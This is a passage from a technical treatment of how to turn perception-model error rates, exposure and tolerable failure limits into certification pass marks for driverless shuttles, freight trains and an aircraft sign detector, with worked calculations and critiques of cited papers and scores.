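The calculation is easier to check when each factor has its own evidence. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a template for the part of a safety case that connects a perception model's test results with the vehicle's crash rate. For each hazardous situation, it splits the probability of a crash caused by misperception into three factors.

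P(crash) = P(situation) × P(misperception | situation) × P(crash | situation and misperception)

The vertical bar means "given". The three factors are encounters per hour, misses per encounter and the chance that a miss becomes a failure. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an analysis method for automated driving based on ISO 21448, similarly separates exposure to crash-relevant conditions from the probability of hazardous behaviour under those conditions.

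The exposure comes from the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, and the misperception rate comes from tests of the perception model. To estimate the last factor, Salay and colleagues suggest simulating the situation many times with artificially inserted misses and counting the crashes. When the manufacturer retrains the model, only the misperception rate needs new tests, as long as the vehicle still drives the same way.

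The paper's worked example is a car approaching a stopped car at 40 km/h, with PointPillars as the detector. It shows how to get from misses in single images to a miss that affects safety.

The car's tracking software drops a detected object only after the detector misses it in nine consecutive images. In a simulation of the worst case, the car crashed only if it then stopped braking for about half a second, or five more images at ten a second. A dangerous misperception therefore requires at least 14 misses during the approach, which lasts at most 55 images. Salay and colleagues measured the miss rate per image on KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe. They added a margin for sampling error and calculated the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 images, separately for ordinary and crowded scenes.

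| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Images tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per image | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit with 99% confidence margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 images | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper limit on share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two probabilities by the shares in the last row gives about 1 dangerous misperception in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes account for nearly 90 per cent of that figure because their sample is small, even though the detector missed a smaller proportion of cars in them. Using the measured 4.5 per cent instead of the upper limit would reduce the probability for crowded scenes from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 10 million. A developer who took the high share as a sign that the detector is weak in crowds might retrain the model, when it would be better to collect more images of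 crowded scenes.

For exposure, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every junction and a junction every 500 m. The car travels 1.11 m between images, so about one image in 450 marks the end of such an approach. They conservatively set the chance that a failure causes a crash to 1. Multiplying these by the failure probability of 0.0001 per encounter gives 2.2 in 10 million. This looks low because it is a probability per image. At 36,000 images an hour, it amounts to about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 125 hours. Counting encounters gives the same result, since a car at 40 km/h passes 80 junctions an hour and 80 × 0.0001 is 0.008.

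This figure is an upper limit for a single type of situation and includes several pessimistic assumptions. The calculation also makes one optimistic assumption, that misses in successive images are independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this is wrong for unusual-looking cars.

Separating ordinary from crowded scenes is one case of a more general method. The assessor divides encounters by the conditions that make detection harder, such as rain or low sun, and multiplies the miss rate in each condition by that condition's share of encounters. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, find that ISO 21448 defines the terms for this poorly. The standard uses "occurrence" for the probability of meeting conditions that trigger wrong behaviour, and "exposure" for being in a scenario where that behaviour can cause harm.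 It never formally defines occurrence, and it takes its definition of exposure from a standard about malfunctions. For the shuttle, low sun belongs to occurrence and a pedestrian in the path belongs to exposure.

Multiplying detection error rates by exposure as if the two were unrelated can give a badly wrong failure frequency. The miss rate in each condition must be weighted by that condition's share of encounters, not its share of operating time. Suppose the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in low sun and 1 in 100,000 otherwise, and low sun takes up 5 per cent of operating time. Weighting by time gives about 6 misses in 100,000 encounters. But if the sun is low when children walk to school, 20 per cent of encounters may happen in low sun, and the true figure is then about 21 in 100,000.

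Exposure may also change with the vehicle's behaviour. Salay and colleagues expect exposure to stay the same when a new perception model replaces an old one, unless the driving rules account for the model's weaknesses, for example by avoiding busy roads. Discussing another risk model, Putze and colleagues argue that exposure to scenarios cannot be independent of the driving system. Their objection is strongest when exposure data come from human drivers, as in the motorway study. The shuttle's operator could count encounters during trial runs with a safety driver on board, using the driving software that will go into service.

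### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies the miss term to a complete railway design, in which cameras look for obstacles on the track ahead of an unstaffed freight train travelling at up to 120 km/h. It takes one failure in 10 million hours as the tolerable rate, where a failure means the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. This definition amounts to setting the chance that a miss becomes a failure to 1.

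Each detection module has two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. Based on published results, Gleirscher and colleagues think that neither type of channel currently misses fewer than 2 per cent of obstacles, and they assume 4 per cent for each in their example. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both miss the same obstacle is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.

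The assumed exposure is two events in 24 hours, where an event is an obstacle on the track or a period of degraded camera data.

failure frequency of one module = 2/24 per hour × 0.0016 ≈ 0.00013 per hour

The paper gives this product as 0.00006, which is less than half the correct value. The mistake does not affect the conclusion, because both values are hundreds of times the limit. The paper later puts a module's failure rate below 0.0002 per hour, which agrees with the corrected figure.

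Gleirscher and colleagues then combine three modules, and the train brakes as soon as the modules disagree. An obstacle now goes undetected only if all three miss it.

failure frequency of three modules = 2/24 per hour × 0.0016³ ≈ 0.00000000034 per hour

This calculation is correct. It gives one failure in about 3 billion hours, nearly 300 times better than the limit requires. Two extra modules reduce the failure frequency by a factor of about 400,000. Each of the six channels misses one obstacle in 25, but the whole system misses one in about 240 million.

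This improvement depends entirely on the channels missing obstacles independently. Suppose that one obstacle in 10,000 is of a kind every channel misses, such as a dark tarpaulin on the track at night. However many modules the train carries, the failure frequency is then at least 2/24 × 0.0001, or about 0.000008 per hour, which is more than 80 times the limit. To stay within the limit, the channels together may miss no more than about one obstacle in 830,000.

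Gleirscher and colleagues give several reasons to treat the channels as independent. The channels have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. Fog or snow can affect them all, but they expect at least one channel to detect that its images are useless, and the train then stops. The remaining risk is that two channels classify images in a similar way, and they propose a statistical test for this. For each image, software identifies the pixels that determined each channel's output, and a chi-squared test, a standard check for association, shows whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developer retrains the network.

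The paper proposes this test but reports no results from it. Even if the result were favourable, two channels that rely on different parts of an image could still both fail when the whole obstacle is too dark. A test on a few thousand images also could not rule out a shared miss in one obstacle out of 830,000. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, so they base certification of the detector on UL 4600 instead.

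### Testing whether detectors fail independently

Experiments can test whether detectors fail independently. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran up to five different detection models on the same 2,000 images from a driving simulator. They counted both misses and false alarms as errors, and measured the share of objects that at least one model handled correctly. All the models made errors on the remaining objects.

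| Number of models | Handled correctly by at least one | Errors shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 93.2% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 4.4% |

If five models each made errors on 20 per cent of objects independently, all five would be wrong on about 0.03 per cent of objects. The measured share was 4.4 per cent, more than 100 times as high, and adding the fifth model reduced it by only 0.6 percentage points.

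The results for pairs show that the choice of models matters. Nagao and Machida also report how often both models in a pair were right, and we can use the two figures to calculate the largest overlap that independent errors would produce.

| Pair of models | Errors shared by both | Most to expect if independent |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% |

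The two YOLO models share about four times as many errors as they would if their errors were independent. FCOS and SSD, whose designs differ more, share almost twice as many as they would if independent. Adding cameras helped less than adding models. With one model and five cameras mounted within 1.2 m of one another, the shared errors came to 9.7 per cent, about the same as with two different models and one camera.

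These percentages do not transfer directly to a train or a shuttle. The images are synthetic, and the simulator labelled every object automatically, so some of the shared errors may concern objects that hardly any detector could see. The test also counts single images, not encounters. None of the models was a conventional image-processing channel like the one in the train, which might miss different obstacles than a neural network would. But the experiment is a good reason not to multiply miss probabilities without evidence that the channels fail independently. A certifier should ask for a measured count of the encounters on the intended route that all channels missed together, and use that figure in the formula.

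Redundancy also affects false alarms. The train assessment leaves these out because its model only generates situations with an obstacle or degraded data. A train that brakes whenever any of six channels reports an obstacle will also brake whenever any of them gives a false alarm.

Suppose the shuttle runs both models A and B and brakes if either reports a pedestrian. In the best case, they never miss the same pedestrian, and the miss term disappears. If their false alarms never coincide either, the shuttle has 0.03 false alarms an hour, each with a 0.001 chance of causing a failure, which gives 0.00003 failures an hour. If it brakes only when both models agree, then under the same assumptions the false alarms disappear but the misses add up to 1.5 in 100,000 encounters, and 20 × 0.000015 × 0.1 is again 0.00003. With either rule, the shuttle has 3 failures in 100,000 hours, the same as with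 one model.

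## Setting the pass mark from a tolerable failure rate

Three failures in 100,000 hours is three times the limit in the shuttle example. That limit is only an example. A real certifier can take one from aviation guidance or an industrial standard, or work one out from the accident record of human drivers. The certifier then has to convert the limit into a rate that a detection test can measure.

### Limits in aviation and industry

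The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sets stricter limits for failures with worse consequences. Its *AC 25.1309-1B*, a guide to showing that an airliner's systems are safe enough, gives these limits.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort for passengers, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
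| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The limits apply to the average probability of a failure per flight hour, which the applicant normally calculates by dividing the probability of the failure on a flight of typical length by that length in hours. The limits are approximate, and the FAA may accept a result of up to twice the limit for major failures and three times the limit for the two worst classes. A calculation that meets the limit is some evidence of safety but not necessarily enough, and the FAA also expects engineering judgement. It does not require a calculation for minor failures.

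IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety functions in industry, starts from the risk that would exist without the safety function. The gap between that risk and the tolerable one determines a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and each level represents roughly another tenfold reduction in risk. Each level also has a maximum permissible rate of dangerous failure, which Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) list in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*.

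| Level | Rarely used functions, per use | Functions in continuous operation, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The limit for the driverless freight train, one failure in 10 million hours, is the same as the hourly limit for SIL 3.

Choosing the wrong column can make a poor detector look excellent. With 20 encounters an hour, a shuttle that fails in one encounter out of 10,000 meets the per-use limit for SIL 4. But it fails once every 500 hours on average, a rate 200 times the hourly limit for SIL 1. The per-use column is for equipment such as an emergency shutdown valve, which may sit idle for months. A pedestrian detector on a busy street is in continuous use, so the hourly limit applies. Applying either column to a learned model also goes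 beyond the standard's intended use, because IEC 61508 uses these rates for hardware and has separate requirements for design errors.

### Human drivers as a benchmark

For road vehicles, many proposals start from how often human drivers kill or injure people. Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, takes the US figure for 2020, 5.5 deaths in 10 million hours of driving, and divides it by the hourly number of safety-critical decisions, such as whether the object ahead is a person or a plastic bag. Lala assumes 10 such decisions an hour on a motorway in good daylight and 100 in city traffic, at night or in bad weather.

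| Conditions | Critical decisions per hour | Acceptable misses per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 0.000000055 (1 in 18 million) |
| Difficult | 100 | 0.0000000055 (1 in 180 million) |

Lala considers a miss rate of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent excellent for most learning algorithms. Even 0.01 per cent is 1,800 times the tolerable rate for good conditions. The comparison is rough because a vehicle can base one decision on many images, so its miss rate per decision can differ from its miss rate per image.

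The result depends on several assumptions. Lala attributes every road death to a failure of human perception and acknowledges that the limit would be stricter if only some deaths were. The calculation also treats every miss as fatal, which makes the limit too strict because errors in traffic are often harmless. It uses the same number of deaths per hour for both rows, so the tenfold difference between them comes entirely from the assumed number of decisions. Human drivers presumably have more fatal accidents per hour in some conditions than in others.

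The limit also depends on which harms the certifier counts. Oboril and colleagues counted severe injuries as well as deaths, and their accident rate for German motorways is 14 times Lala's figure. They asked for an automated car to be more than seven times better than that. A certifier therefore has to specify more than "as safe as a human driver" to set a limit.

The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, as adopted in 2022, suggest an indicative limit of one death in 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The European Transport Safety Council objected to this freedom when the rules were in draft, arguing that authorities should set the acceptable level of safety. The rules also contain requirements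 with no permitted failure rate. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace.

The assessor still has to convert deaths per hour into failures per hour. Suppose one failure in 100 is fatal when a shuttle travels at 20 km/h. One death in 10 million hours then corresponds to one failure in 100,000 hours, the limit in the shuttle example. This leaves no allowance for deaths from other causes, such as faulty brakes. If the assessor reserves half of the limit for those, perception may fail only once in 200,000 hours.

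### From failures per hour to misses per encounter

To set a pass mark, the assessor divides the tolerable failure rate between misses and false alarms, then works backwards through the failure-frequency formula to find the error rate allowed for each.

permissible misses per encounter = failures per hour allowed for misses / (encounters per hour × chance that a miss becomes a failure)

permissible false alarms per hour = failures per hour allowed for false alarms / chance that a false alarm becomes a failure

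Suppose the certifier in the town example allows one failure in 100,000 hours, split equally between misses and false alarms. Each may then cause 0.000005 failures an hour. With 20 encounters an hour and one miss in ten becoming a failure, the pass mark for misses is 0.000005 / (20 × 0.1) = 0.0000025, or one miss in 400,000 encounters. With one false alarm in 1,000 becoming a failure, the pass mark for false alarms is 0.000005 / 0.001 = 0.005 an hour, or one every 200 hours. Model A misses pedestrians at four times the allowed rate and raises false alarms at twice the allowed rate. Model B misses pedestrians at twice the allowed rate and raises false alarms at four times the allowed rate.

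The same pass mark can be stated as a mean time between misses. Berk et al. (2017) express a target level of safety as an acceptable mean rate of safety-relevant perception errors, the inverse of the mean time between them. For the shuttle, which has 20 encounters an hour, one miss in 400,000 encounters is one miss in 20,000 hours.

Neither figure specifies how often the detector may miss a pedestrian in a single image. Goldman and Tsotsos compare the two kinds of rate directly. In their example, a classifier that fails once in 100 million images is unusable in a car with an acceptable failure rate of once in a billion images. They recognise that other parts of the car could catch an error, but leave this out of the comparison. Pai includes it and arrives at a pass mark of one miss in ten images.

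### Pai's derivation for a sign detector

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. He adapts it from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) and keeps that paper's limits. Because the pilots also look for signs, the assessment classes loss or malfunction of the alert as minor and limits it to one in 1,000 flight hours, or 4 in 1,000 over a four-hour flight. Several components can cause the failure. A fault tree, which shows how component failures combine, allots 4 in 10,000 per flight to signs that the detector misses. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 because an aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average.

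Pai gives that last figure "per flight" in one place and "per taxi operation" in another. It should be a limit per sign, because it has already been divided by the number of signs. "Per taxi operation" means the same thing if the aircraft passes one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back, but "per flight" would count the two signs twice.

The system has 12 images in which to recognise a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (about 15 m/s) and has to detect the sign from at most 85 m away. The aircraft covers 46 m in the 3 seconds the pilot needs to react, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 m. That leaves 19 m, or about 1.2 seconds, for the 12 images, which implies a rate of roughly ten a second. The software confirms the sign if at least 6 of the 12 images contain a detection, in any order, so 7 or more misses cause it to fail.

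Pai treats each image as an independent trial with the same miss rate p. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution.

P(sign not confirmed) = sum over k from 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k)

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 images are misses, so C(12, 7) is 792. (Two of the paper's formulas misprint the last exponent as n − 1. It should be n − i, which is 12 − k here.) With a miss rate of 0.1, the k = 7 term is 792 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^5, or about 0.000047, and the other five terms raise the total to 0.00005. The system would fail to confirm one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the limit.

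A recall of only 0.9 per image can therefore satisfy a strict limit per sign, because seven misses in 12 independent images are extremely rare. The failure rate per sign is sensitive to the miss rate, because its main term contains the seventh power of the miss rate. At a miss rate of 0.2, the system would fail to confirm about one sign in 256, 78 times as many as at 0.1.

The failure probability reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 at a miss rate of about 0.124. Pai treats this as the highest acceptable true miss rate and sets the pass mark in testing at 0.1, equivalent to a recall of 0.9. According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19, required only five detections, and used a different distribution with little justification. The binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4 in 10,000 for that combination, twice the limit.

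The gap between 0.1 and 0.124 allows for sampling error, since a test can only estimate the true miss rate. Pai sets the tolerance ε at half the gap, 0.012, and the chance δ of a larger deviation at no more than one in 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of the inputs, gives the number of samples the test needs.

number of samples ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

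If the detector misses 10 per cent of the signs in such a test, the true rate is very probably no higher than 11.2 per cent. The samples must be independent and representative of the airports where the system will operate. Images from the same approach are not independent, so a cautious tester would use one image per approach. At two signs per flight, collecting 26,393 images would take about 13,000 flights. Pai calls the number a pessimistic worst case and suggests other methods could reduce it.

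The pass mark also depends on whether the limit applies per sign or per flight. If 2 in 10,000 were the limit per flight, with two signs on each flight, the limit per sign would be 1 in 10,000 and the highest acceptable miss rate would fall to about 0.111. A detector with a miss rate of 0.1 would still pass, but the gap between its rate and the highest acceptable rate would shrink by more than half. Because the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of this gap, the test would need about 120,000 images.

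### When misses occur together

Very little changes in front of the aircraft in 1.2 seconds, so if faded paint or low sun hides a sign in the first image, it will probably still hide it in the twelfth. SMIRK's misses also tended to be consecutive.

Suppose 1 per cent of signs are dirty or partly covered, and a detector misses them in every image. It misses the remaining signs in about 9 per cent of images. Its overall miss rate is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.091 = 0.1, so it passes Pai's test. Yet it fails to confirm at least 1 per cent of signs, 50 times the limit.

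A less extreme pattern of misses can also cause trouble. Another detector's misses are independent within each approach, but its miss rate is 0.2 in the one approach in ten that has low sun and 0.089 in the other nine. Its overall miss rate is again 0.1.

| Detector with an overall miss rate of 0.1 | Signs not confirmed | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Same miss rate in every approach, independent images | 1 in 20,000 | One quarter |
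| Miss rate of 0.2 in one approach out of ten | 1 in 2,400 | Twice |
| 1 per cent of signs missed in every image | 1 in 100 | 50 times |

A test that measures only recall cannot distinguish these three detectors. If a detector otherwise behaves as Pai assumes, with a rate of 0.1, it can miss about one sign in 6,700 in every image before it exceeds the limit.

The assumption matters even more when the limit is stricter. If no pilot were watching for signs and an assessor classed a missing alert as hazardous, the limit would fall by a factor of 10,000, to one unconfirmed sign in 50 million. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, the highest acceptable miss rate per image would fall only from 0.124 to 0.031, so a network that misses a sign in 3 images out of 100 would still pass. But to meet the limit in practice, fewer than one sign in 50 million could be so faded or badly lit that the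 network misses it throughout the approach, and no airport survey could show that.

Under an FAA rule for equipment, any set of failures counts as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. By the same reasoning, 12 misses caused by one dirty sign count as one miss, and the relevant rate is how often such signs occur.

Pai accepts that successive images are correlated, but defends the binomial model by saying that he uses it only to set requirements. Testers must check the finished system against those requirements with realistic, correlated images, and they may not use the binomial formula to show that it passes. He also argues that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is always wrong. He concludes that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction".

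The first part of this defence is sound. One of Pai's ten requirements is that fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 go unconfirmed, and the detector that always misses 1 per cent of signs would violate it. But the other part doesn't show that a recall of 0.9 is enough, because the same detector meets the recall requirement. Only the requirement on whole approaches protects against repeated misses, and 26,393 separate images can't show whether a system meets it. Recall is a useful preliminary check during development, but a certifier should not accept it as the pass mark.

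In another of the ten requirements, Pai limits the share of misses within an approach to 0.187, the mean plus one standard deviation, which allows at most 2 misses in 12 images. This limit would be too strict if it applied to every approach, because a detector with a miss rate of 0.1 would have three or more misses in 11 per cent of approaches, even if the images were independent.

A more practical check is to record whole approaches and count the signs the system leaves unconfirmed. In 500 approaches, a detector that misses independently at a rate of 0.1 would almost certainly confirm every sign, while one that always misses 1 per cent of signs would leave about five unconfirmed. A fairly small test can therefore expose a serious violation of the assumption, but it cannot establish that the limit is met. A detector that always misses one sign in 1,000 has a failure rate five times the limit,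 yet it has a better than even chance of confirming all 500 signs.

### False alarms when there is no sign

Pai's derivation covers only approaches in which a sign is present. He assumes that the camera works and that the airport has no other sign or object that the network could mistake for a No Entry sign. Yet the fault tree's limit of 2 in 10,000 applies to every malfunction of sign detection, including a false confirmation. Pai allocates the whole limit to misses and none of it to false alarms. He acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic and plans to extend the model.

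The omission affects the choice of confirmation threshold, because requiring fewer detections reduces missed signs but increases false alerts. If an aircraft taxis for ten minutes per operation without passing a sign, ten images a second gives 6,000 images, or 500 separate groups of 12. If the network reports a sign in 2 per cent of empty images, and these errors are independent, the binomial formula also gives the probability of a false alert in each group.

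| Detections required | Highest acceptable miss rate per image | Missed signs at a miss rate of 0.1 | False alerts per taxi operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | 0.172 | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 890 |
| 6 of 12 | 0.124 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 37,000 |
| 7 of 12 | 0.083 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 2.2 million |

Requiring six detections is the only option that keeps the sum of missed signs and false alerts below the limit. Requiring five results in the fewest missed signs, but the false alerts alone are more than five times the limit. Requiring seven nearly eliminates false alerts, but the missed signs alone exceed the limit.

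Like the figures for misses, these false-alert figures assume that errors are independent from one image to the next. If the network mistakes a round red advertisement beside the taxiway for a No Entry sign, it will probably do so in most of the 12 images, and the crew will get a false alert every time they pass the advertisement.

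## Combining the quantities in one formula

A certifier who sets separate limits for misses and false alarms may reject a model that is safe enough overall. For example, if the overall limit is one failure per 100,000 hours, split equally between the two kinds of error, each may cause at most 0.5 failures in that time. A model with 0.7 failures from misses and 0.1 from false alarms exceeds the limit for misses, although its total of 0.8 is within the overall limit. The certifier can avoid this by using a single score that combines both failure rates and comparing it with the overall limit.

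### What existing scores measure

No published score seems to combine all six quantities (the four detection counts, failure frequency and exposure), and certifiers seem to have no generally accepted formula. Each existing measure covers only some of the quantities.

The statistical measures in ISO/IEC's report on robustness, such as accuracy, precision and miss rate, cover the four counts. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reproduces them. The measure closest to exposure is prevalence, the share of test cases that contain the object, but it doesn't measure how often the object appears on the road.

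A testing tool from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, reports several figures separately. For a classifier of small images, the institute's *Results of the Robustness Evaluation* gives an accuracy of 0.83, a stability of 0.85 for correct predictions and 0.44 for incorrect ones, and four other figures. Averaging them would make little sense, because stability is no advantage when the prediction is wrong.

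Lindland's guide to hazard analysis covers exposure but uses no detection counts. Its closest equivalent to a score is Cpk, a manufacturing index that divides a safety margin by three standard deviations. Lindland applies it to the distance by which a vehicle clears an obstacle, and treats a path with a Cpk of at least 2.0 as free from unreasonable risk. At 2.0, the margin is six standard deviations, which a normally distributed error would exceed about once in a billion cases. But a pedestrian the detector misses has no measured distance, so the miss cannot lower the index.

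The motorway calculation by Oboril and colleagues comes closest to a complete score, and the three scores below are constructions that follow a similar approach. Each takes the failure frequency, which already combines detection errors with exposure, and compares it with a limit.

### Three ways to compare a failure frequency with a limit

Let F be the failure frequency and T the tolerable failure rate. In the town example, F is 3 failures per 100,000 hours for both model A and model B. T is 5 failures per 100,000 hours here, a looser limit than before, chosen so that the models pass in some places and fail in others.

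| Score | Formula | Model A in town | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | T / F | 5 / 3 = 1.67 | 1 |
| Logarithm | log₁₀(T / F) | 0.22 | 0 |
| Value between 0 and 1 | T / (T + F) | 5 / 8 = 0.625 | 0.5 |

With the stricter limit of 1 per 100,000 hours, the same model would get 0.33, −0.48 and 0.25, and fail on all three.

In any one setting, the three scores rank models in the same order. If r is the ratio, the other two scores are log₁₀(r) and r / (1 + r), which both rise whenever r rises. The choice between them therefore affects only how easy the result is to read.

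The ratio has a direct meaning. Model A could fail 1.67 times as often and still meet the limit.

The logarithm is better for large gaps because each whole point stands for a factor of ten. In the motorway study, the research detector would have caused a collision about every 0.4 hours, against a target of one in a million hours. The ratio, 0.0000004, is hard to take in, but its logarithm is −6.4. Counting the three misses as three events, instead of counting every image, raises the logarithm to −5.6. A reader can see at once that this correction helps by less than a factor of ten and leaves a gap of more than five points.

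The value between 0 and 1 is the easiest to misread, because a score of 0.625 can be mistaken for a probability or a mediocre exam mark. Good models also get nearly identical scores. A model that is 100 times better than the limit gets 0.990, and one that is 1,000 times better gets 0.999. A model with no recorded failures gets a 1, however short the test was.

The ratio is probably the best of the three for a certificate, but only if T and F appear beside it. Otherwise an applicant could raise the score from 0.33 to 1.67 by assuming a limit five times looser, without changing the vehicle.

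### Why weighted sums depend on scaling

A weighted sum may look simpler, because it needs no failure frequency. Someone might reward recall and precision and subtract a penalty for exposure.

score = 0.4 × recall + 0.4 × precision − 0.2 × encounters per hour

Suppose one applicant has a detector with 95 per cent recall and 90 per cent precision for a town with 20 encounters an hour. Another has a detector with 80 per cent recall and 70 per cent precision for a road with 2 encounters an hour. The scores are 0.74 − 4 = −3.26 and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so the second application ranks higher. If the assessor measures exposure in encounters per second instead, the penalties almost vanish and the scores become 0.739 and 0.600. The first application now ranks higher because of a choice of unit that has nothing to do with safety.

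Even if the sum leaves out exposure, the weights for recall and precision are still arbitrary. The sum also barely changes with recall at the level of performance that safety requires. Suppose Model A has a recall per encounter of 99.999 per cent and Model B has 99.9995 per cent. With a weight of 0.4 for recall, this difference changes the score by 0.000002, although Model A has twice as many failures from misses.

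The score in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) is a weighted sum of this kind. Its two parts, S_D and S_T, account for how relevant errors are to a collision and how much time perception needs.

S = w_D × S_D + w_T × S_T

Both parts lie between 0 and 1, so units cannot distort the result, but users can choose any weights that add up to 1. The paper describes the score as not intuitive to interpret and adds five verbal classes. A score of up to 0.2 means a high risk of fatality, and a score between 0.2 and 0.4 means a risk of serious violation. The class also depends on the weights. A system with parts of 0.1 and 0.5 scores 0.18 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but 0.30 with equal weights, which moves it out of the worst class.

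Weights are legitimate when they stand for something an assessor can measure. In the failure-frequency formula, the weight on a miss is the number of encounters per hour times the chance that a miss becomes a failure. An assessor can get these numbers wrong, but others can check them.

### Counting exposure twice

A score that lists failure frequency and exposure as separate inputs invites a mistake. Because exposure seems to be missing from "failures per hour", an assessor may multiply by encounters per hour to put it in. But the assessor has already used the 20 encounters an hour in town to calculate the 3 failures per 100,000 hours. Multiplying by 20 again gives

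0.00003 failures per hour × 20 encounters per hour = 0.0006 failures × encounters per hour²

This unit has no meaning, and no certifier has a limit to compare it with. Counting exposure twice also exaggerates the differences between places. As the next table shows, Model A fails about 9 times as often on a street with 100 encounters an hour as on a road with 2. The error would raise that ratio to more than 450, partly because it multiplies false alarms by encounters, even though the formula counts false alarms per hour of driving.

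Two similar calculations are correct. Dividing failures per hour by encounters per hour gives failures per encounter, which is the right figure if the limit applies per encounter. For Model A in town, it is 0.0000015. Multiplying failures per hour by hours of operation gives an expected number of failures. Exposure here means hours of operation, which the failure frequency does not already include. A shuttle that runs 12 hours a day on 250 days a year operates for 3,000 hours, so Model A would have an expected 0.09 failures a year, or about one every 11 years.

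The same reasoning applies when the failure frequency comes from an operating record. If a fleet has driven for a million hours and had 30 failures, those failures already reflect every miss, false alarm and encounter on its routes. The detection counts can help explain the record, but an assessor should not multiply the failure frequency by them.

### The same models on other roads

Models A and B have equal scores in town only because the town has exactly 20 encounters an hour. Suppose the operator also wants to use them on a country road with 2 encounters an hour and on a city street with 100. The error rates and chances of failure stay the same.

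| Setting | Encounters per hour | Model A: failures per 100,000 hours | Model B: failures per 100,000 hours | Ratio for A | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country road | 2 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.17 | 2.38 |
| Town | 20 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| School street | 100 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

On the country road, Model A is clearly better. Pedestrians are rare there, so most failures come from false alarms, and Model A produces half as many. On the school street, most failures come from misses, and Model B is better, although neither model meets the limit.

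Any comparison of models' robustness must therefore name the place where they are used. *CODEI* (2025), a method for choosing the sensors and software of mobile robots, records ranges for each perception system's miss rate and false positive rate, separately for each class of object, appearance and environment. A certificate should be just as specific and cover a model on a stated route.

When an operator moves a model to a busier route, failures from misses increase with the number of encounters, but failures from false alarms do not. Both models have 3 failures per 100,000 hours in the town. On the school street, which has five times as many encounters, they have 11 and 7. Multiplying the total by five would give 15 for both, which is too high. The correct figures can't be calculated from the total alone, so the applicant has to report failures from misses and from false alarms separately.

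A route with several settings raises another problem. If a shuttle spends half its operating time on the country road and half on the school street, averaging the scores gives different answers from averaging the failure frequencies. The average failure frequency is 6.1 per 100,000 hours for Model A, above the limit, and 4.55 for Model B, below it.

| Method | Model A | Model B | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
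| Average the frequencies, then take the ratio | 0.82 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Average the two ratios | 2.31 | 1.55 | 1 |
| Average the two logarithms | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Average the two values between 0 and 1 | 0.559 | 0.560 | 0.5 |

All three averages of scores let Model A pass when it should fail. They also rank the models differently, although the underlying scores rank them the same way within each setting. In the averages, the excellent result on the country road offsets the bad one on the school street, which it cannot do in reality. An assessor should average the failure frequencies, weighted by operating time, and then calculate a single score from that average. Even then, an acceptable average can hide a street where the model is dangerous.

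### Fog, low sun and the stop-sign experiments

The miss rate varies with weather and light, so the formula needs a further breakdown by these conditions. In this invented example of Model A's misses in town, encounters in low sun or fog make up 15 per cent of all encounters but account for about two thirds of the failures from misses.

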